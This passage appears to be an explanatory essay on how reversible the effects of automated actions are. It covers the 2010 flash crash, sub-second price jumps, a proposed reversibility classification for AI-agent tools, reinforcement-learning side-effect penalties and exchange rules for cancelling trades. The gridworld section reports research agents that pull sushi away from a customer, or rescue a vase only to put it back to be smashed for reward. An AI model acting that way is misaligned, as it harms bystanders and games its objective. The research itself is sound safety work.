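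Terrence Duffy, testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, the exchange's owner, said the fall ended with a drop of 12.75 index points in about 500 milliseconds on the sale of 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010). He said the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell then widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond, and the exchange's software paused the market.

Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the software pauses trading when it finds that executing a chain of "stop" orders would move the E-mini by more than six points. Many traders leave these orders, which go to market only once the price reaches a chosen level. If selling pushes the price down to that level, the order adds more selling, which may push the price down to the level of the next order. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then ran an auction to find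 a new starting price, as it does each morning. Duffy reported that the market reopened at 1,056.75 and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

The pause in trading lasted five seconds, hardly longer than many drivers need to take over an automated car. It gave buyers, human or automated, a chance to place orders before the next sale could push the price lower. This did not require anyone to investigate the market crash, which nobody could have done in that time.

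Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many small investors had placed stop orders to protect themselves from a decline, and these now triggered sales in a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture traded at one cent and was back at $39.51 a minute later. Anyone who had sold at one cent still bore the loss unless the exchange later cancelled the trade.

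### The dispute over what started the crash and what stopped it

In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give other traders a false picture of supply and demand. It alleged that his conduct had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. He settled the following year. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports sanctions of over $38 million and his admission that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book (the list of offers to buy and sell) and created artificial prices on several days, including 6 May.

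His orders totalled $170 million to more than $200 million, or 20 to 29% of all the sell orders in the E-mini book, according to Hedgeweek's summary of the court's order. His program changed them more than 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts' worth were traded. But he cancelled them at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, so they could have contributed to that part only by weakening the market beforehand.

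Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a different paper with the same title, thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. They reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from those being traded. They also found that imbalances that deep in the book barely predict later price movements. The large sell order in an already nervous market was enough to explain the crash. Their paper came out ten months before the settlement, but Sarao's admission does little to weaken it, since a trader can admit to creating an imbalance without knowing how far it moved the market.

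They also conceded that they could not rule him out, because some trading programs might have reacted to imbalances deep in the order book, and researchers cannot inspect those programs. Aldrich and colleagues compared the market that afternoon to a system near a critical point, in which any of millions of actions could have set off the fall.

A third explanation concerns the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep the price of the same thing roughly equal across markets by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, which would have left the large seller dependent on the buyers in a single market. A summary of the work in INSEAD Knowledge adds that prices for the same stock diverged across exchanges just before the crash,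 and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. This explanation is compatible with the official account, since a large order does more damage if buyers in other markets cannot help absorb it.

Researchers also disagree about the recovery. CME Group (2010) told regulators that pauses like its own soften the effect of brief shortages of buyers, and urged them to require similar pauses in the stock markets. CME Group was praising its own product, but the timing supports its claim, since the E-mini began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed.

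Aldrich and colleagues noticed that, from about the start of the crash, trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were reaching the public record later and later, so traders were seeing out-of-date prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, at nearly the same moment as the pause, the late reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders withdrew when they could no longer trust their data, and came back when they could tell which prices were out of date. But the delays may equally have been a symptom of heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations "preliminary and tenuous", and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

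The pause probably helped, though we can't tell how much from one crash. It also had the advantage that nobody needed to know the cause before trading stopped. The exchange's software measured only how far the next trades would move the price, so it could act whether the cause was a clumsy program, a spoofer or late data. Investigators with the complete trading records still disagreed about the cause years later, and nobody watching at the time could have identified it in five minutes.

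### Price jumps faster than a person can react

Most sudden price jumps involve only one stock and end before anyone could respond. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share-price records from 2006 to 2011 for such jumps. They counted a fall if the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and lost more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds, and they counted rises by the same test in reverse. They found 18,520 events, about a dozen per trading day. Two of the events they illustrate lasted 25 milliseconds each.

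For comparison, they cite evidence that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, people need at least about one second to notice a signal and physically react to it. A person fails the timing condition for intervention before they even begin to understand the problem and decide what to do.

Johnson and colleagues also argued that markets behave differently below this threshold. The sizes of events lasting longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern common in financial data in which large movements are rarer than small ones by a predictable factor. The pattern broke down when they included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 milliseconds for rises. They interpreted this as a change from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase" in which algorithms alone determine prices.

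Their explanation is a model of crowding. It contains *N* traders, who each watch the last *m* price movements and choose among a few strategies for responding to them. A longer memory allows more distinct strategies, and the model has 2^(m+1) of them in total. What matters is the ratio:

> strategies per trader = 2^(m+1) ÷ N

When this ratio is well above one, traders spread out over many strategies, their orders largely cancel, and the typical price swing grows roughly with the square root of *N*. When it is below one, many traders unknowingly share a strategy and all buy or sell together, and the typical swing grows roughly in proportion to *N*.

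If 1,000 traders use the last 12 price movements, they have 8,192 possible strategies, and the standard deviation of the price swings is about 30 in the model's own units, according to its formula. If they use only the last three movements, there are 16 strategies, with more than 60 traders for each on average, and the standard deviation rises to between 144 and 204. Johnson and colleagues think the second case resembles trading at timescales below one second, because a program that must act extremely fast has to be simple and cannot consult much history.

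The model does account for why, in their data, events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000. It also points to a possible remedy: adding a few traders whose strategies oppose the popular ones shrinks the model's largest swings by about a factor of ten. Doing this in a real market would require knowing which strategies are popular, and trading firms keep that secret.

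The argument's weak point is that it infers the kind of trader from the speed of the event. A person can spend a minute deciding to sell, then send one large order that the exchange fills within milliseconds from dozens of smaller ones. The price then ticks down ten times in a row, far faster than anyone could react, even though a human started it. How long a jump lasts depends on how fast the exchange matches orders, and is only weak evidence of how the trader decided.

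Henrichs and colleagues report an earlier finding by their research group that in 60% of the ultrafast events of 2007 and 2008, the trigger was a single large market order. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price, and "large" here refers to its effect on the price, not necessarily to the number of shares. This does not explain the other 40% of events, and machines may have sent many of the large orders. But the finding makes it hard to attribute all 18,520 events to algorithms reacting to one another.

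### Thin markets

Henrichs and colleagues then extended the work to 2014 and 2021, using 100 heavily traded stocks in each year and almost the same definition of an event. They think the main cause of these events is a momentary shortage of orders. Suppose that buyers are offering $100.00 for 200 shares, and the next-best offer is $99.00. A sale of 300 shares would use up the first offer and push the price down by 1%. If other buyers had been offering $99.99 and $99.98, the same sale would barely have moved the price.

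Their data fit this account. The largest price jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, the opposite of what we would expect if huge orders had caused them. The gap between the best prices to buy and to sell, which widens when orders are scarce, was on average already widening before an event began. Most events happened just after the main trading session opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when traders are cancelling many of their orders. Since any trader can cancel an order, Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it does not matter whether people or algorithms were involved. However, they did not have the full order book, and they do not rule out other mechanisms.

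Part of Johnson and colleagues' argument holds even if thin markets explain why prices jump. The jumps end before a person can respond, and fast programs may be among the traders who cancel their orders and leave the market thin. But slowing down the algorithms would not prevent a jump that starts when one ordinary order reaches an empty order book.

Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but a third of the 2021 events happened on one day. On 28 January, as investors who had bet on prices falling were forced to buy, there were 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. Without that day, the 2021 total is 969, still 84% higher than in 2014. This increase does not establish that markets are becoming less stable, because the two samples share only 81 stocks and two separate years are not enough to show a trend. The counts also cannot be compared directly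 with the 18,520, because Johnson and colleagues did not restrict their search to the same 100 stocks.

### Whether prices come back

If a price returns at once, a jump that nobody could stop may do little harm. Henrichs and colleagues measure this with a recovery ratio, which compares the price *n* trades after a jump with the prices at its start and end:

> recovery ratio after n trades = (price at end of jump − price n trades later) ÷ (price at end of jump − price at start of jump)

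A ratio of 0 means the price stayed where the jump left it, and a ratio of 1 means it returned to its level before the jump. If a share falls from $100 to $99 and then trades at $99.25, the ratio is 0.25. A negative ratio means the price kept moving in the direction of the jump.

Henrichs and colleagues found that after most events, in all the years they examined, the price stayed at the extreme it had reached. The quick recoveries Johnson and colleagues described in their two examples were therefore not typical. A few prices came back almost completely after one trade, and a few moved further away. Whether a price would recover almost fully or only in part became clear within the first 50 to 100 trades, and the proportions changed little between the 50th and 100th trades.

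A lasting fall in price may be harmless, because the new price may be a better estimate of what the share is worth. This is more plausible just after the market opens, when traders are still working out the day's prices, than in the middle of a quiet afternoon. The ratio cannot distinguish such a correction from a harmful fall. It also doesn't measure what individual traders lost. Someone whose stop order sold 100 shares at $99 during a one-second fall has lost $100 compared with the price a moment earlier, and doesn't get the shares back even if the price fully recovers.

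A typical sub-second jump moves one stock by around 1%. By comparison, the whole market lost about 5% in a few minutes in the flash crash, and Knight lost $460 million. The sub-second jumps are by far the fastest of these failures and leave people no chance to intervene, but each one does far less harm than Knight's error, which people could have stopped at any point in 45 minutes.

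## What makes a harm reversible

Whether a harm is reversible depends on what has to be restored, and for whom. After a share price falls and recovers, an investor whose stop order sold near the bottom can still be poorer.

"Undoing" a mistake can mean several things. Restoration returns the affected state exactly to what it was. Compensation makes up for a harm by a further action, such as a refund, without restoring the earlier state. Containment only stops a harm from growing. When a pipe bursts, turning off the water contains the damage and an insurer's cheque compensates for the carpet, but neither restores the photographs the water ruined.

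Restoration and containment are easy to confuse because one action can restore one thing and only contain the harm to another. Suppose a company's software posts a confidential sales figure on a public page, and an employee deletes the message ten minutes later. The deletion restores the page but only contains the leak, because it stops new readers from seeing the figure while the people who have already read it still know it.

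Suppose a payment system wrongly takes $900 from a tenant's account and the bank refunds it two days later. If the rent came due in between and the payment bounced, the refund restores the balance, but the tenant still owes a late fee and has an annoyed landlord. A refund before the rent was due would have restored nearly everything. The recovery window is the time after an action is complete during which people can still restore or compensate for its effects. In this example, the window for full restoration closed on the day the rent was due.

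Restoring an earlier version can also do damage. If an AI agent garbles a shared report at 10:00, a colleague adds two pages at 11:00, and somebody restores the 9:59 version at noon, the restoration removes the agent's mistake but also deletes the colleague's pages.

### Three requirements for putting things back

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, tried to turn such distinctions into rules that software can apply before an AI agent acts. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

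- **A record.** Somebody has saved the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- **Authority.** Whoever is acting already has the power to write that state back, without another person's help.
- **No outside effect.** Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A detailed log of an agent's actions may meet the requirement for a record without enabling anyone to undo them. The public message fails the requirements because outsiders read it. The tenant's refund fails the authority requirement because the bank has to agree to reverse it, and payments have their own legal rules about reversal. The shared report may meet every requirement if the colleague counts as an insider, but restoring it still destroys her work. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat the survival of later legitimate changes as a separate test.

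They then sort actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Reading a record | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and knowable cost, to a state accepted as equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
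| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or make up for the effect | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without approval |

An action takes the highest class among its effects, and an action the software does not recognise counts as R4. The classes describe what happens when an action succeeds as requested, so they do not cover tool malfunctions.

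The classes also do not measure how bad a mistake would be. A birthday greeting e-mailed to a customer is R4 because it cannot be taken back once the customer has read it, while an error in a lower class might leave someone without a month's income until the money is returned. An organisation that required approval strictly by class would spend a lot of time reviewing messages that could do little harm.

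Another problem with R2 is that, in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the party whose action is being classified decides whether to accept the leftover difference, not the party harmed by it. That is reasonable for a stray table in one's own database, but in the case of the tenant's late fee, it would let the payment company decide that a refund was good enough.

### How far a reviewer agreed with the labels

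Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools that AI agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. They labelled 333 tools R0. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 R4 and only 31 R1. The protocol lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no mark for compensation. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the developers' marks into their own classes, the result differed from the draft label for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

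Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft label for 75 (51%), was higher for 67, and was lower for six. Some of the mismatches came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count a possible failure.

The disagreement is concentrated in the middle of the scale:

| Draft label | Tools rated | Reviewer agreed |
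|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool because those classes are rare. Weighting each class by its size in the full list raises the agreement to about 74%, but most of that agreement is on tools that change nothing or have effects that clearly can't be undone, which people can classify without much help. The reviewer confirmed the label for only one of the 31 tools whose effects were labeled exactly restorable in the draft.

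Even so, this was a weak test. Sufi is one of the two authors, and he approved an AI's proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings. At least one proposal was wrong because the AI overlooked that a "find" tool can also write a file. The figures therefore don't establish which labels are right. They do suggest that people can't settle whether an action can be undone until they specify who would undo it and who might be watching.

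### Trying to undo things

The recovery experiments are better evidence because the researchers carried out an action, tried to undo it and compared the result with the original. They began with text files, simulating an agent's edit and then trying to reverse it in three ways. The first method restored the whole saved copy. The second restored it only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's changes. The researchers ran each method in four situations on four variants of the text, 48 trials in all, and the outcome never depended on the variant.

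| Situation | Restore whole copy | Restore only if untouched | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Later work erased | File left alone | File left alone |
| No saved copy available | Edit withheld | Edit withheld | Edit withheld |

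In the last row, the agent never made its edit because there was no saved copy, so the software treated the edit as R4. Where a method left the file unchanged, the agent's mistake stayed in it until a person fixed it. The merge did best, but only when the two edits did not conflict, and a conflict becomes more likely the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

The next tests used Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code, called commits. The draft label for making a commit was R1, because a standard command, the soft reset, removes the commit and keeps the files. This worked in the ordinary case. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, however, the reset brought back the files but lost the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress. When another contributor had made a commit after the agent's, going back by one commit removed the contributor's commit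 from the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on disk. Adding a check that the latest commit was the agent's prevented this error.

In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a newly created table normally returned the database to its earlier state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind, a harmless leftover of the sort R2 allows. If someone had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table erased that row too. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that checked only for a match would have passed despite the lost row.

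The draft classified changing an existing record as R4, and the experiment shows why. The database committed the change when the tool finished, so SQLite's own undo command could no longer reverse it. But when the researchers had saved the old value first, they could restore it, even after someone had changed a different record. If someone had since changed the same record, their method left the newer value alone. The action was the same whether or not they had saved the old value, so whether it could be reversed depended on the saved copy.

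Whether a draft typed into a web page survives closing the tab also depends on preparation. In a test that closed and reopened the tab, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text from an editor with formatting. When the page had saved every keystroke locally, all three recovered everything. Nobody could correctly classify how reversible closing a tab is without knowing the browser and the page.

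Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to check particular claims, used invented data, and made the changes one after another, so two people never wrote at the same time. The experiments can refute a claim that an action is always reversible, as they did for the Git commit, but an organisation can't use them to predict how often its own attempts to undo something will work.

### Reversibility as a way back

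Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, had worked on a similar question for years in simulated worlds. They treated an action as reversible if the agent could get back to where it was before it acted.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made this exact. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

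> R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any way of acting can achieve

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90 and one a hundred steps away has 0.37. A state the agent can never get to has 0. If γ is exactly 1, distance stops mattering and *R* is the best achievable probability of ever getting there.

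The simplest way to score an action's irreversibility is then 1 − R, measured from the current state back to a baseline such as the starting state. But this score reaches its maximum after any action the agent cannot perfectly undo, so if an agent has broken one vase, the score does not rise any further when it breaks another ninety-nine.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed averaging over all states instead:

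> relative reachability penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

This penalty measures the share of possible states that the agent can no longer reach. A room with three vases, each either whole or broken, has eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them while every vase is whole. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is whole, so with γ set to 1 the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one of the eight states, and the penalty is 7/8, or 0.875.

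The size of the damage now affects the penalty, but each further loss adds less. In a room with many vases, breaking the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001, because by then most combinations of broken and intact vases are already out of reach. The measure counts lost states rather than broken vases, and it ignores how much the vases are worth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback.

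The measures were tested in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a box blocked the agent's shortest route. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. Strictly, neither push was reversible, because the agent ended up in a different place even after moving the box back from the side. The simple score therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the side.

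Another test showed that the choice of baseline matters. A conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. When the relative reachability penalty used the room's starting state as its baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been irreversible. Restoring the 9:59 version of the report makes the same mistake of treating everything that has happened since the start as damage.

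Comparing the room with how it would have been if the agent had never acted caused a different problem. In a version with a vase on a conveyor belt, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. The baseline that worked best compared the later consequences of each action with those of doing nothing at that one step.

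Computing routes between every pair of states is feasible only in very small worlds, so later work tried to learn reversibility from experience. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that agents usually lack the working knowledge of physics needed to judge whether an action can be undone. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler substitute, training a program to guess which of two events came first. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, so something irreversible probably happened between them. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, which suggests that closing the door is reversible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a learned classifier to check whether an agent's current state was irreversible, as part of a method for deciding when the agent should call for an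 intervention.

### Adding an undo button

The program in *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) combined an estimate of reversibility with a rollback. For each action, it recorded how often the agent got back to its earlier state within a set number of steps, and reduced the agent's reward when the chance of return was low. It also returned the agent to its previous state when an action turned out much worse than expected.

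In one of the two simulated tasks, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing one point per step and 100 per fall. Over 100,000 runs, an ordinary learner fell an average of 2.2 times per run, and the combined method cut that to 0.004. But rollback alone averaged a slightly better score than the combined method, −175 against −180. The reversibility penalty alone scored −428, worse than the ordinary learner's −400.

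The other task, driving a simulated taxi, suggests how rollback achieved this. The ordinary learner attempted about 110 illegal pickups or drop-offs per run. With the combined method, almost no illegal actions remained, but the program carried out about 111 rollbacks per run. The agent apparently still made about as many mistakes as the ordinary learner, and the program cancelled each one.

That is a strong argument for having an undo button, but it is little reason to believe that real systems have one this good. The simulator can set the agent back perfectly at any moment, in one step, and the program recognises a bad result as soon as it arrives. Knight Capital's staff had no such reset and could not recognise the problem immediately.

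The cliff also exposes a gap in judging reversibility by reachability. An agent that steps off the edge from the starting square loses 100 points and is immediately put back on that square, so by this measure nothing irreversible has happened. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their measure counts the time a return takes but ignores other losses.

Reachability can also count too many harms as reversible because it assumes the best possible route back. A company's lost data may count as recoverable even though none of its employees knows how to recover it or has permission to try. The result also depends on what the description of the state includes. A gridworld's state lists the positions of boxes and vases, but not what a bystander saw. Adding people's memories to the description would deal with the deleted message, but it would also make almost every earlier state unreachable, because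 somebody nearly always remembers something.

### Whether anything is reversible

Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs one way. If someone plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those hours are gone. Similarly, a file restored after an hour was still missing for that hour. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how we describe it, and every act does if the description is narrow enough.

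Sunstein, a legal scholar, describes irreversibility as "a kind of amplifier" that makes a serious harm worse but does little to a trivial one. The practical question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect, and how much it matters if nobody does. People take no special precautions against losing a wisdom tooth, although the loss is permanent, but the loss of a large forest full of wildlife is serious enough to warrant them.

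This reply seems right, so anyone who sees a label like R4 should still ask how much was lost. The missing hour matters if a surgeon needed the file then. Some harms also shrink by themselves. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, distinguishes effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that somebody has to reverse. An embarrassing but unimportant message may be forgotten within a week, while a leaked password remains dangerous until its owner changes it.

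Sunstein also argues that some losses, whatever their size, differ in kind from anything offered in exchange. People who mourn an extinct species, for example, do not think of it as a financial loss. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if what can be done "is not enough", and adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is enough. Compensation works well for a wrongly charged fee, because one dollar is as good as another, but badly for a family's only photographs, however generous the payment.

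### What keeping the option to undo is worth

Economists have put a value on avoiding irreversible choices. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Preserving the forest lets people decide whether to cut it down later, when they know more about what it is worth, while new information can't help once the forest is gone. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value.

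Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a proposed ring road through the public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

The same reasoning applies to an automated action. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 with probability 0.2. If someone catches the trouble in time, undoing the action costs 15 in place of the 100. Call the probability of catching it in time *q*. Then:

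> expected value = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × [15q + 100(1 − q)] = −12 + 17q

On average, the action loses 12 if nobody ever catches a failure and gains 5 if somebody always does, so it is worth taking only if *q* is above 12/17, or about 0.71. If undoing a failure meant a loss of more than 40, the action would not be worth taking even if somebody caught every failure.

Now suppose that a short delay would reveal for certain whether the action will go well. Someone who waits can act only in the good cases and gains 8 on average, minus any loss from the delay. If nobody can undo a failure, the best alternative to waiting is not to act at all, so the delay is worth up to 8. If somebody catches and undoes every failure, acting at once is already worth 5, so the delay is worth at most 3. Being able to undo failures therefore makes waiting less valuable, but doesn't remove its value entirely.

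An irreversible loss of 30 instead of 100 illustrates Henry's point. Acting immediately now gains 2 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages goes ahead. But waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 6.

Waiting has this value only if it brings information. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD makes the chance to learn more a condition for quasi-option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. Holding an agent's action for an hour gains nothing if nobody reviews it during that time. Delay can also use up the benefit of acting or miss the opportunity entirely, and Sunstein points out that both acting and waiting may cause irreversible losses.

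Speed lowers *q*. A slow action gives people two chances to catch a mistake, first during the action and then during the recovery window. Suppose each chance succeeds half the time, independently of the other, and recovery costs 15 whichever one succeeds. Then *q* is 0.75, and the action gains 0.75 on average. At machine speed, people can't catch the mistake during the action, so *q* falls to 0.5 and the same action loses 3.5 on average.

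Losing the earlier chance to stop a mistake matters less if people are good at catching mistakes afterwards. With a 95% chance of catching the mistake during the recovery window, losing the earlier chance lowers *q* only from 0.975 to 0.95, and the action still gains more than 4. A deleted file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days is close to this case, so it makes little difference whether the deletion took a millisecond or an hour. Speed does more harm when the recovery window is short. If readers copy a leaked message within minutes, for example, a leak that nobody stops at once may be irreversible by the time anyone looks.

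## Cancelling trades and payments after the fact

Software can complete a trade or payment in milliseconds, but an exchange or bank may still be able to undo it hours or months later. The recovery window depends mostly on who has the power to reverse the transaction, on what grounds and by what deadline. Unlike restoring a private file, reversing a transaction takes money or shares from the other party, who may have done nothing wrong and may already have used them.

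### The trades cancelled after the flash crash

US exchanges can cancel, or "break", a trade that is "clearly erroneous", meaning its price was so far from the market price that it must have been a mistake. The buyer gets the money back and the seller the shares.

In the 2010 flash crash, the exchanges set the threshold for cancelling trades after the trades had taken place. Late that day, Nasdaq and NYSE Arca announced that they would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. New York time at prices at least 60% above or below the last price before 2:40, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). Shares in the brewer Boston Beer had fallen from $56 to one cent and recovered. If the last price before 2:40 was $56, the threshold was $22.40. Someone whose stop order sold at $22 would have got the shares back,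 while someone who sold at $23 would have lost $33 a share.

The exchanges cancelled the more than 20,000 trades beyond the 60% line. Many more trades at badly depressed prices stood, according to FOW's summary of the official report, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. More than 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 prices, so up to 40 million shares traded further away, including those in the cancelled trades.

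### How cancellation can hurt the people who keep buying

Suppose a share was worth $40 before a crash. A trader buys 1,000 of them at $15, which helps stop the fall, and sells them a minute later at $30 for a profit of $15,000. That evening the exchange cancels the purchase, because $15 is more than 60% below $40, but lets the sale stand, because $30 is only 25% below. The trader now owes 1,000 shares. If the price has returned to $40, buying them costs $10,000 more than the sale brought in.

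If the trader thinks the exchange will cancel the purchase with probability *p*, then:

> expected profit = $15,000 × (1 − p) − $10,000 × p = $15,000 − $25,000p

Buying loses money on average if *p* is above 0.6, and a cautious trader would stop buying well before *p* got that high. Cancellation becomes more likely the further a price falls, so the risk to buyers is greatest when the market most needs them.

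In 2010, when trading firms' systems shut down automatically, staff had to decide whether to resume. They told investigators they had considered the risk that exchanges would break trades and leave them holding one side of a position. They also worried about false data, their own losses and a disaster they had not yet heard about, so nobody can say how much of the withdrawal came from the fear of cancellation. But the official report concluded that uncertainty over which trades would be broken can make firms less willing to trade. Many firms also complained that the exchanges had picked the 60% line through an opaque process.

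A firm that had known the cancellation threshold in advance could have bought at 20% or 30% below the earlier price without worrying that the trade would be cancelled. So the 2010 experience is a better argument against unpredictable cancellation than against cancellation itself. In September 2010 the exchanges introduced fixed percentages for cancelling trades and gave up much of their discretion to depart from them.

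### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Knight Capital's software failure tested the new rules less than two years later. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed irregular trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). In those six, it cancelled only trades priced at least 30% away from the day's opening price.

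Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists the resulting cut-offs. Wizzard Software had closed at $3.50 the day before and briefly traded above $14. The exchange cancelled trades in the stock at $4.68 or more. Someone who had sold at $14 had to give the money back, while someone who had sold at $4.60 kept it, although that price was nearly 28% above the opening price implied by the cut-off.

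Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have spared it some of the losses, and the SEC refused. The firm's chief executive, Tom Joyce, said this was an error by any definition and "we would have liked to see more flexibility" (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, replied a few months later that "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes. In Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she said the important message was that the rules on breaking trades would stand and regulators would not go beyond them.

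The people who traded with Knight did not know at the time that its orders were a mistake, though Joyce was right that everyone knew afterwards. Many would have resold or hedged the shares within minutes, so cancelling 4 million trades would have given thousands of them the same problem as the trader who bought at $15. It would also have weakened other firms' reason to test their software. Knight's shareholders bore the loss instead, and gave up 70% of the company to the investors who rescued it.

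### The thresholds now in force

Exchanges today cannot cancel most trades made during the main trading day, even when they are clear mistakes. They rely instead on price bands, a range around the recent price outside which their software should not execute a trade. NYSE Chicago explained the change in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), published in the Federal Register. The exchange argued that preventing a bad trade could be considered better protection than cancelling one, and that traders had asked for years for certainty that trades inside the bands would stand.

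Exchanges can still review a few daytime trades. Some securities, such as rights and warrants, have no price bands. Sometimes the bands are unavailable, or a malfunction lets a trade through outside them. The bands can also be set around the wrong price. NYSE Chicago gave the example of a company that merges every ten shares into one, so a $5 share should become a $50 share. If trading opens at $5 anyway, the software sets the bands at $4.50 and $5.50, and trades within them are around 90% below the correct price. An exchange officer can then substitute a sensible reference price and cancel the trades that were too far from it.

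The percentages below come from *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) last amended in October 2022. FINRA oversees US brokers and applies this rule to trades in listed stocks made off the exchanges. It coordinates with the exchanges so that they treat the same event consistently. The daytime column applies to securities without price bands. For other reviewable daytime trades, FINRA uses the percentages that define the bands.

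| Reference price or type of event | 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. | Outside those hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

An evening trade in a $60 share can be clearly erroneous if it is $3.60 away from the reference price, but the gap has to be $18 if the error affects twenty securities at once. FINRA undoes less of a widespread error because, in its view, a large event may affect so many trades that the market needs immediate finality. An officer reviewing a trade in a single stock may also consider other factors, such as news or a system malfunction, but cannot do so when an event involves five or more securities.

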